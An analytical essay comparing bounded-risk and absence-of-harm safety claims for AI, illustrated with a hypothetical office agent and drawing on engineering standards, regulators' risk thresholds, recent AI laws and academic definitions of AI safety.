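# Should AI Safety Claims Promise Bounded Risk or the Absence of Harm?

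## What a safety claim says

A safety claim is a statement that a system is safe, in a stated sense, when used in a given setting. Two kinds are common for AI systems. An absence-of-harm claim is a claim that the system will not cause a given kind of harm at all, while a bounded-risk claim is only that the risk of that harm stays below a stated limit. The choice between them determines how much evidence a developer needs and what would prove the developer wrong.

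Speakers often don't say which sense of "safe" they mean, so two people can reach opposite verdicts while agreeing on the facts. Something like this happened in 2026 to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment (roughly, models acting in ways that a fully informed person would find clearly objectionable) as low, up from "very low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In November the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), whose signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

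The signatories were judging conduct. They accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that does the work of building better AI, while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also objected to its use of "safety branding" to court investors and employees. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the Center's further charges that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Such a group is unlikely to share an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and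 the text they signed contains none.

Both verdicts could be true, because a developer can run models that are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe this year while following a plan that eventually leads to one. The rating concerns models that existed in the summer of 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that it leaves out the risk from future models. The signatories worry about systems that are still unfinished and about power becoming concentrated in one company.

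A person might also accept the rating and still find the risk too high. A one-in-a-hundred chance of rain is low, but few people would call a city safe if it had the same chance of being destroyed. Anthropic's rating is a word, not a number, and the signatories didn't say what level of risk would have satisfied them, so readers can't tell from the two texts whether the parties disagree about the size of the risk.

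### The basic terms

A hypothetical example helps define the terms. A large firm gives an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, access to the firm's client records and email. The agent looks up contracts, answers queries and follows up on missing signatures. It handles one million tasks a day and must not disclose confidential data.

Harm is the damage that a safety claim is about. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) traces how the word has widened. In system safety, it first covered physical injury, then damage to property, and later damage to psychological well-being and the environment. The debate on AI has added discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. For the office agent, the harm is that confidential client data reaches somebody with no right to see it. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as an address field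 that autocompletes to the wrong Martin, or an incoming email in which an outsider has hidden an instruction to forward a file.

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, usually by multiplying the two. Suppose that without safeguards the agent leaks data once in 100,000 tasks, or ten times a day, and that an average leak costs the firm and its client $20,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a day. The firm then adds a filter that reads outgoing mail and stops 99 of every 100 leaks. A leak now gets through once in ten million tasks, or once every ten days on average, and the expected loss falls to $2,000 a day. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is called the residual risk.

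Multiplying probability by cost loses some information. A $20 million leak of the entire client file about once in 27 years also comes to $2,000 a day, but a sensible firm would not treat it as the same problem. The inputs are also uncertain, and the $20,000 figure is itself a guess. Habli warns that risk is not "an objective truth to be discovered and calculated", because it depends on things like the quality of the training data and how people use the tool in practice.

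Whether one leak every ten days is good enough is a separate question. A tolerable risk is one accepted in a given context by whoever has the authority to accept it. The firm's directors may be content with the figure while its clients are appalled. Habli wants anyone who calls a risk unacceptable to establish first to whom it is unacceptable and in light of what other considerations.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case for the office agent might start from the leak rate, divide possible leaks into those caused by wrong addresses, wrong attachments and planted instructions, and include test results for each, along with the assumptions behind those results. Habli values safety cases because they make implicit reasoning explicit, so that outsiders can challenge it.

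A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. "The agent will never leak" is falsifiable, since one leak would refute it. "The agent is designed with privacy in mind" is hardly falsifiable, because its maker could keep saying it after any number of leaks.

The party that carries the burden of proof has to supply the evidence, and loses the decision if the evidence falls short. If nobody has tested the agent, who carries the burden determines whether it goes live on Monday. The agent stays switched off if the vendor has to prove it safe, and goes live if the clients have to prove it dangerous.

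### The six parts of a claim

As an absence-of-harm claim, the vendor's promise fits on one line:

> The office agent will not disclose confidential client data.

The bounded-risk version is longer:

> In the twelve months after release, version 3 of the office agent will send confidential client data to an unauthorized person in at most one in ten million tasks. This limit applies when the outgoing-mail filter is on and the requests come from the firm's own staff. Confidence in the limit is 95 percent.

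The longer text has the six parts that a complete claim of either kind needs: the system, the setting, the harm, the limit, the period, and the confidence in the limit. In the absence-of-harm version, the limit is zero and the vendor has left the listener to fill in most of the rest.

The system in the claim is "version 3, with the filter on". Without those words, the vendor could test the agent with the filter and sell it without, or sell a new model under the old name and keep the old test results in the brochure. In the figures above, the filter alone cuts the leak rate by a factor of one hundred. The firm never runs the model by itself, so a claim about "the model" does not describe the system the firm uses.

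Claims about general-purpose AI typically leave out the setting, which is a fault because safety depends on context. Habli observes that developers often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose or context, while the companies that deploy the models often lack the access they need to estimate the likelihood of harm themselves. The office agent that rarely leaks when trusted staff give it orders may leak a great deal once strangers can write to it, because some of them will try to make it leak. The setting also changes if an understaffed office stops checking the agent's drafts, even with the same software.

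A safety claim has to define harm precisely enough to settle cases that seem minor but could matter in a legal dispute. For example, it should be clear whether harm includes showing a client's file to a colleague in the wrong department, or writing a summary that names no one but lets a well-informed reader work out who the client is. The definition also has to address intent. By the convention that Habli describes, unintended harm is a safety accident and malicious harm is a security event, so a vendor who promises "safety" without mentioning attackers may later argue that the promise didn't cover a planted instruction. The definition also has to cover harms other than leaks, since an agent that never leaks anything may still delete the records.

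Without a limit, the claim is only that "the risk of disclosure is low". One person may take that to mean one leak a year, while another takes it to mean one a week. Both may sign the contract, and nobody can later show that the vendor was wrong by counting leaks.

The period matters because small risks add up. If each task has probability *p* of a leak, and tasks are independent, the chance of completing *n* tasks without a leak is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For an agent running at the limit of one leak in ten million tasks, and handling a million tasks a day, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent on the first day, 50 percent within a week and 95 percent within thirty days. Over the full year, the firm should expect about 36 leaks. For a 95 percent chance of a whole year with no leak, it would need a rate of roughly one in seven billion tasks. An end date is also useful because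 last year's figure becomes outdated as staff find new uses for the agent and outsiders find new ways to trick it.

Confidence is the part of a claim that people most often leave out, and they tend to confuse it with the limit. The limit is a bound on how often the agent leaks, while the confidence describes how strongly the evidence supports that bound. At 95 percent confidence, if the true leak rate were above the limit, a test result this good would occur at most one time in twenty. Suppose two vendors both promise at most one leak in ten million tasks. One has watched a very large number of tasks. The other ran a thousand and saw no leak, but an agent that leaks once in 10,000 tasks, or a hundred times a day at this firm, would pass the same test nine times in ten. If neither vendor states a confidence, a reader can't tell the two promises apart. Habli makes the general point that freedom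 from unacceptable risk is rarely, if ever, certain, and that people can only communicate it with a degree of confidence.

The short version is what a client wants to hear, and it matches what the firm owes the client, who never agreed to be one of the 36. It is also easy to refute, since a single leak disproves it without any statistics. But the vendor has no honest way of knowing that it is true. A vendor could know that the long version is true, but would have to say openly that some clients will probably suffer the harm.

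### Why engineers gave up absolute safety

Engineers faced this choice long before AI, and people still cite William Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976) for their answer. Lowrance wrote it after a study under the auspices of the US National Academy of Sciences. In *Public safety*, a *Physics Today* editorial, Davis (1976) drew out the point that scientists and engineers can only measure or estimate risk, not evaluate safety. He thought the public and many scientists needed to understand this. The public or its representatives then decide whether the risk is acceptable, and calling a thing safe announces that decision.

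On this view, one reason to reject absolute safety as a goal is that nobody can deliver it. Healy (1978), in *What is hazardous?*, puts "Nothing is absolutely safe" first in a list of factors for anyone trying to define an acceptable risk. Designers miscalculate, builders make mistakes in carrying out the design, and even flawless work leaves a low probability of failure.

The other reason is that refusing one risk usually means taking another. Davis argued that policymakers could not make an intelligent decision about the relative safety of nuclear power because complete analyses of the risks and benefits of coal and other competing sources did not exist. Likewise, if the firm rejects the office agent because it isn't perfect, clerks will send the emails, and they sometimes pick the wrong Martin too. If they do so once in a million tasks, clients will suffer ten times as many leaks as the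 agent's limit allows.

Healy adds that any risk needs a compensating benefit. The office agent fits this condition less well, since the firm keeps the savings while its clients are exposed to the leaks. Under Lowrance's division of labor, that complaint concerns the decision to accept the risk, which is not up to the engineer who measured it. Much of the dispute over Anthropic can be divided the same way. The company published an estimate of a risk, and a thousand people objected to what it was doing and to its standing to do it "in the name of the greater good".

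The division between measurement and judgment is less clean than Davis suggested. If Habli is right that risk is partly a social construct, then people make judgments before they measure anything, when they choose which harms to count and how serious a leak would be. An engineer who doesn't count leaks to a colleague in the wrong department has already accepted that risk on the clients' behalf, probably without noticing.

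Engineers also kept trying to remove hazards altogether. Hansson (2006) points out in *Safe Design* that designers face some hazards to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability, and a numerical limit doesn't help with those. The firm could, for example, block the agent from sending any email outside the company. As long as the block held, no client's data could leave by email, and nobody would need to estimate how often the agent would have tried to send it. But the agent could no longer write to clients, which is most of what the firm bought it to do.

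## How standards and laws define safety

Engineers who follow the main safety standards remove hazards where they can, then accept a limited amount of risk from the rest. Almost all of those standards define safety as keeping risk within that limit. They usually take this wording from *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51. The international standards body ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, publish the guide for committees that draft other standards.

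The third edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, published in April 2014, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". The definition of safety has changed little since the first edition, in 1990, which used the words "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm".

ISO and IEC use "safe" to mean protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", which leaves out any hazard that nobody has recognized. They advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" because readers are likely to take "safety" as an assurance that there is no risk.

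Designers should still first try to change the product to remove or reduce the hazard. Where that isn't reasonably possible, they should add guards, and they should rely on warnings last. The order matters because guards fail, people get around them, and users ignore instructions. For the office agent, blocking all outside email belongs to the first step and filtering outgoing mail to the second.

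ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. Leaking a client's contract is arguably none of these, so the vendor could call the agent safe by that definition even while it was sending confidential files to strangers.

### Variations on the definition

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down an overheating chemical vessel. Its second edition (2010) defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". The entry *safety* in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, specifies that this is risk "to the outside", meaning whatever surrounds the equipment.

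IEC 61508 adds a way to turn the limit into a design requirement. Engineers compare the risk without protection to the tolerable risk, and the gap determines how reliable the protection must be. Suppose a vessel would burst once in ten years without a shutdown system, and the tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in every thousand times the plant needs it. For functions that run continuously, the standard's top grade requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours.

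ISO 26262, now in its second edition (2018), applies to electronics in road vehicles. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out its definitions as a chain. Safety is "absence of unreasonable risk", and a risk is unreasonable if people judge it "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The harm is narrower than in Guide 51, since only injury to people counts, and only when a malfunction causes it. (A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with cars that work as designed but misjudge the road.)

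Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, observe that carmakers tend to assess hazards one at a time and treat the car as safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require adding the risks up, so a car with 500 hazards could pass if each were just below the threshold for unreasonable risk. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, covers a vehicle's overall risk, but it lets the manufacturer set the acceptable level in its own safety case.

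The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, defines safety in a way much closer to absence of harm, as "freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness", or damage to equipment, property or the environment. The definition has no qualifier like "tolerable" or "unreasonable". Read literally, it means that no missile could ever be safe. However, according to a presentation from NDIA, the US defense industry's association, the 2012 edition limits hazards to conditions that could lead to an "unplanned" event, so a death that the weapon's operator intended is not a mishap.

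In practice, the Pentagon's engineers also work to a limit on risk. They eliminate hazards "where possible" and minimize the risk from the others. An acceptable risk is one that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", and more serious risks need approval from more senior officials. In *System Safety*, Fairley, Pyster and Squires make the same distinction between safety in general, which they call "freedom from harm", and the engineering discipline, which aims at acceptable risk within the constraints of cost, time and effectiveness.

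The procedure retains part of the absolute idea, because the 2012 edition added a probability level called "Eliminated" for hazards that designers have removed entirely. An engineer can therefore claim absence of harm for one hazard and bounded risk for the system that once contained it. This seems to be the most sensible use of the absolute definition, since a designer can check whether a particular fuel tank is gone, but not whether anything else will ever hurt someone.

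Both ideas also appear in the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. Its section on safety says that AI systems should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. Much depends on who defines the conditions, even though the requirement sounds absolute. Organizations should also aim for a residual risk that "does not exceed the risk tolerance". NIST does not set a tolerance, so each organization chooses its own. The framework covers privacy and security under separate headings, so the office agent's leaks are again not a safety matter.

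The main ISO/IEC standards on AI depart further from Guide 51. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers how an organization manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing their risks. Both use ISO's general definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are the organization's own. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 must also assess what its AI could do to individuals and society, but it decides for itself what is acceptable. A certificate therefore shows that the company manages risk systematically, but not that any product's risk is below a particular level. For AI inside a safety function, such as an emergency brake, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) builds on the approach of IEC 61508.

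| Standard | Harm covered | Limit | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 (third edition, 2014) | Injury; damage to health, property or the environment | Tolerable risk, without a figure | Drafting committees or manufacturers, in light of society's values |
| IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) | Much the same as Guide 51 | Tolerable risk, which engineers convert into a failure rate | Regulators, industry bodies and the parties to a project |
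| ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) | Injury to people from malfunctions | Unreasonable risk, usually hazard by hazard | In practice the manufacturer, in light of society's moral concepts |
| MIL-STD-882E (2012; GlobalSpec lists a change dated September 27, 2023) | Death, injury, illness; damage to equipment, property or the environment | None in the definition of safety; acceptable risk in the procedure | Defense officials, more senior for greater risks |
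| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (version 1.0, 2023) | Danger to life, health, property or the environment | The organization's risk tolerance | The organization |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Effects on the organization's objectives, on individuals and on society | The organization's risk criteria | The organization |

### How a tolerable level gets a number

None of these standards sets an acceptable level of risk. In established industries, regulators usually do. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly define that level and companies have to show that they meet it.

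*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats a yearly risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for the public. Below 1 in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable" for both groups. A scale in a presentation by Billarand (2022) likewise has a band that is tolerable for workers but unacceptable for the public except in exceptional circumstances. Two relevant differences are that workers are paid and that, as ISO/IEC mention, an employer can control risk through training and protective equipment in a way that isn't possible in people's homes.

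Between the upper and lower lines, a risk is tolerable only if the employer has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The legal meaning of this rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An ordinary cost-benefit test lets the employer stop when another dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. The gross disproportion test requires more spending than that, and the employer must show that it spent enough. HSE sets no fixed ratio of cost to benefit, but practitioners often use ratios between two and ten, with higher ones for graver risks.

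HSE applies the rule to deaths and injuries, but the office agent's leaks can illustrate the arithmetic. With the filter on, the agent leaks about 36 times a year at $20,000 a leak, an expected annual loss of $730,000. A second filter would stop nine in ten of those leaks, which is worth $657,000 a year, and its maker charges $1.5 million. The second filter fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the firm has to buy it under a disproportion factor of three because the price is only 2.3 times the benefit.

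About four leaks a year remain. A third filter, equally effective and expensive, would save about $66,000 a year but cost 23 times as much. The firm may decline to buy it, and the remaining risk is then as low as reasonably practicable. If the price falls to $150,000 next year, the firm must buy the filter. The limit changes with technology, which is also why ISO and IEC want drafters to review tolerable risk levels when improvements become affordable. A client who wants to know in advance how many leaks to expect would prefer a fixed number.

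Aviation regulators in the US and Europe require any failure that would cause a catastrophe to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about once in a billion flight hours. They derived this figure from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth caused by failures in aircraft systems. New designs should do no worse, so all system failures together may cause one serious accident in ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failures and allotted each a hundredth of that total. The figure of a hundred is arbitrary, according to European guidance. Still, the method starts from a limit on the total risk from system failures, which Koopman and Widen find missing from ISO 26262.

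Under the safety goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. That risk was about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the plant should add at most about 1 in 2 million. A similar goal applies to cancer. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?* (Koopman, 2023) lists a related rule, "minimum endogenous mortality", under which a new system may have only a minimal effect on overall risk.

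Engineers can't design a pump to meet a limit on a neighbor's chance of dying, so the Commission also uses figures for the reactor itself. Behrens and Özcan give these as less than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years and less than one large radioactive release per million reactor-years. At that rate of core damage, a hundred reactors would have about one damaged core a century. They report that France's limit on core damage is ten times stricter.

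HSE's upper limit on risk to the public is 200 times the US nuclear goal. The figures differ partly because HSE's is a maximum and the US one is an aspiration, but no measurement could show that either is correct. In Lowrance's terms, each figure is a decision, and in these industries readers can at least find out who made it.

### Is an absence of unreasonable risk enough?

Carmakers have no comparable figure for the whole vehicle. They use the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk" instead, which Koopman thinks sets too low a bar. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, a June 2025 talk, Koopman (2025) asked whether people would want to eat poison, something non-toxic, or something edible. Absence of unreasonable risk is the non-toxic option. In his view, it means that a car isn't dangerous enough for a recall, which is how the US road safety regulator uses the idea when it acts against defects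 that pose "an unreasonable risk to safety".

His paper with Widen gives examples from San Francisco, where emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work. The fire department's count later reached 74. Often, a robotaxi that couldn't handle a situation stopped in the road without crashing. This lowered its own risk of a collision but blocked the fire engine behind it. ISO 26262 hardly addresses this problem, because the car did what its designers intended and hurt nobody directly.

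Koopman and Widen also imagine automated cars that halve total road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. Any limit on total risk would allow these cars, but many pedestrians would object. They propose that "acceptable" should mean meeting a set of constraints, including a limit on risk. Other constraints might forbid breaking traffic laws or shifting danger onto vulnerable people. In a related paper, they add requirements to avoid negligent driving and conform to industry standards.

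The best reply is that Koopman's constraints spell out the existing definition of safety, "absence of unreasonable risk", rather than replace it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of Waymo's approach argues that no activity is free of risk, so the definition depends on public consensus about what is acceptable. If society's moral concepts determine what is unreasonable, a doubling of pedestrian deaths can be unreasonable regardless of the change in total deaths.

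Koopman and Widen anticipated this reply. They argue that companies that only want to comply have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation of a definition, so a standard should state what it requires. The reply seems right about the wording, but Koopman also seems right about how companies apply it in practice. Nobody has written down the public consensus on robotaxis, and until somebody does, manufacturers will decide what society's moral concepts require.

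Another reply is that a higher bar leads to more deaths. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* describes a 2017 study from the research institute RAND, which modeled when to allow automated cars. In the model, releasing cars only somewhat better than human drivers saved more people over thirty years than waiting for cars that were 75 or 90 percent better. This is a strong argument against postponing deployment until the cars are nearly perfect. It is weaker against Koopman, who mostly wants other kinds of conditions, such as requiring cars to get out of a fire engine's way. But he and Widen concede that some of these conditions might also reduce net safety.

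### What AI laws require

Laws on advanced AI mostly target frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) comes closest to asking them for a bounded-risk claim. Companies can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. Signatories must always assess four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

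For each systemic risk, the developer must state in advance how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. It defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, and explains which tiers it would accept and why. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, users can find ways around safeguards, and a model can improve after its assessment. If a developer believes that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete 60 percent of the steps in an attack, for example, it might set the limit at 45 percent. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it, which can mean restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it.

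The developer chooses both the 60 and the 45, but must justify them to the EU's AI Office. A tier of this kind also limits what a model can do rather than how often people get hurt. The Code also allows developers to use risk estimates, but a company can write its criteria without stating the probability of a catastrophe. Behrens and Özcan draw a similar contrast between AI, where companies largely govern themselves, and industries in which the state defines the acceptable level of risk.

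California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines the harm precisely but sets no limit on the acceptable risk. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it.

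HSE's 2001 guidance also uses a threshold of 50 deaths. It proposes that an accident killing at least that many people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 years. SB 53 sets a casualty threshold but no frequency limit. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about it, but the law sets no probability at which they must hold a model back.

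The omission fits the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence while policymakers still know little. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check their claims. That is a reasonable way to find out where a limit should go. In the meantime, a developer can comply fully with SB 53 without showing that its models are safe in any of the senses above.

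The focus on catastrophe also excludes a lot. The office agent could leak every file in the firm without causing the kind of harm SB 53 covers. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) made a similar point about SB 1047, an earlier California bill on mass-casualty incidents, by comparing it with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which also covered discrimination and bias. A model that is safe under the bill could still fail the Blueprint, and following the Blueprint would not rule out a disaster.

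New York came closer to setting a legal limit. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The wording is close to that of ISO 26262 and would have raised the same question of who decides what is unreasonable, though under the act a court would eventually have decided. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53.

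The UK has no law on frontier AI safety. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, reports that the government has described AI safety as the "prevention and mitigation of harms". This phrase covers both framings, since prevention suggests the absence of harm and mitigation suggests a limit on it.

In November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI. The first was "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee concluded that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", informed by researchers and industry. AI would then be treated like nuclear power in this respect. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models, couldn't set these definitions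 and thresholds on its own, since it isn't a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that the Prime Minister had taken up many of the report's principles on November 30.

The committee also suggests that Britain may need a statutory duty on AI developers "to prevent harm", alongside targeted rules for known risks. Such a duty could amount to a promise of either bounded risk or no harm. If Parliament modeled it on workplace safety law, developers would have to do whatever is reasonably practicable, and some harm could occur without anyone breaking the law. A strict duty would make every harmful incident a breach, so the thresholds the committee asks for would serve little purpose.

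## How researchers define AI safety

To decide how much harm from AI is acceptable, as the UK committee wants, a government first needs to know which harms count and what makes a system safe. Researchers disagree about both. Some define safety by the level of risk, and others by a proof or by what the designer intended. Some define only the field of research and don't say when a system is safe.

### Risk, accidents and proofs

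Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". This closely follows the wording of Guide 51 but adds the word "use" because safety depends on context. The argument for this definition is that almost no complex technology would meet a stricter one, which is also why engineers gave up absolute safety.

Ordinary speech gives this view some support. Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015) found in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* that people often use "safe" in comparisons, which fits the idea of safety as a matter of degree better than the idea of it as an all-or-nothing property. But they also found that numerical meanings are rare in everyday language. Someone who calls a car safe usually has no figure in mind, so someone has to set a limit deliberately.

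*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" to individuals, environments or institutions. Like Habli, it assigns deliberate attacks to security, arguing that the two problems need different tools. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message along with a checksum, a short number computed from the text. If noise on the line garbles the message, the checksum no longer matches. But an attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum, so Bob needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, tests of the office agent on ordinary email reveal little about how it responds to attempts to trick it.

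This definition has no qualifier like "unacceptable", so a single accidental leak in a century would, read literally, make the office agent unsafe. Leaks caused by planted instructions would instead be security failures, a distinction unlikely to matter to a client whose file has leaked. Lin and colleagues accept that a security breach can cause a safety failure, as when an attacker hijacks a car and it crashes.

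Engineers who work on control systems often want proof that a system is safe. One definition of safety in *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, is that a system stays within a "safe set" of states, as when a drone never hits the ceiling. The safe set must account for the drone's speed as well as its height. If the drone is rising at *v* meters per second and can slow its climb by at most *a* meters per second squared, it needs *v*²/(2*a*) meters to stop. Under a three-meter ceiling, its height *h* must therefore satisfy *h* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ 3. With *a* = 2, a drone that is 2.5 meters up and rising at 2 meters per second needs another meter to stop, so it will hit the ceiling.

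The engineer then proves that the controller never takes the drone from a state inside the set to one outside it. The proof supports an absence-of-harm claim only if its assumptions hold. A gust stronger than the engineer allowed for could still push the drone into the ceiling.

Such proofs are difficult for large AI models, and the workshop's participants noted that proofs often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. A programmer might prove that the office agent sends mail only to addresses on an approved list, but nobody has a formula for whether a summary lets a well-informed reader work out who the client is.

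### Doing what the designer wanted

Many AI researchers equate safety with alignment, which means that a system's goals and behavior match human intentions or values. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that this confuses safety with a system requirement, a statement of what a system should do to satisfy its stakeholders.

Her example of a system requirement is that an automated car must get into the correct lane before a turn. The corresponding safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, traveling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 meters per second squared. A car could meet the system requirement every time and still violate the safety requirement by cutting in front of cyclists.

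Khlaaf holds that safety has to include harm that an intended action does to others. Suppose the law firm tells its office agent to send client files to a marketing partner, and the agent does exactly that. Nothing has malfunctioned, but strangers now have the clients' confidential data.

Alignment researchers could answer that they mean alignment with human values in general, which would rule out betraying clients. Khlaaf replies that even well-meant specifications lead to harms their writers never explored, so someone still has to assess the risks. This is a good reason not to substitute alignment for safety. But Khlaaf also denies that alignment is part of safety, which is harder to defend. She counts failures to carry out the designer's intent as a source of harm, and an agent that ignores its instructions fails in this way. Evidence of alignment can therefore support one branch of a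 safety case, although it doesn't show that the agent is safe when its instructions are harmful.

Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from affecting its environment "in an undesirable or harmful way". This definition doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, but she recommends rating each hazard by severity and probability, using a method based on the Pentagon's MIL-STD-882E. The assessor first needs an operational design domain, which describes the conditions the system was built for. For an automated car, this might be dry highways in daylight. General-purpose models have no such domain, and Khlaaf considers their overall risk impossible to assess because they have so many uses. On this view, the vendor could state a limit on the office agent's risk, but the company that trained the underlying model could not do the same for the model.

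### Which harms belong to the field

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend what they call the Safety Conception, which counts any project aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI as AI safety research. They compare it with a Catastrophic Conception, which focuses on catastrophes from future systems, and an Engineering Conception, which counts only work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

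Some researchers want a definition that explains what existing safety research has in common. Much of that research, such as work on how models process information internally, applies to both current and future systems, and to both small and large harms. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text. A definition based on catastrophe would separate these problems arbitrarily. The Engineering Conception would exclude philosophical work, long central to the field, on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power.

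Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want a definition that helps to reduce harm. They argue that a research community focused on catastrophe will automatically give low priority to some useful projects and leave some experts out of policy discussions. One worry is that a broader community would neglect catastrophes. They reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it did the most to reduce harm, though they suspect it would not.

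The comparison somewhat favors the broad definition because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the broader community ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. A real community might drift toward present harms because they are easier to study. Ranking projects this way also requires weighing a small chance of human extinction against everyday discrimination, and it is controversial whether anyone can do that in a single calculation.

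The Safety Conception also can't be used to determine whether a product is safe for a buyer, because it defines a field, not a property of systems. A team can spend years reducing the harm from a model that remains very dangerous. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that researchers doing this kind of work assume people can measure whether a given harm has occurred. That assumption becomes less secure as the list of harms grows.

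### How a wider meaning affects limits

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) attributes the growth of the list to "concept creep," a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual widening in the meaning of words about harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by children against less powerful children. The word later spread "vertically" to milder acts, such as unintended or single ones, and "horizontally" to new kinds of behavior, such as shunning a colleague or intimidating someone online.

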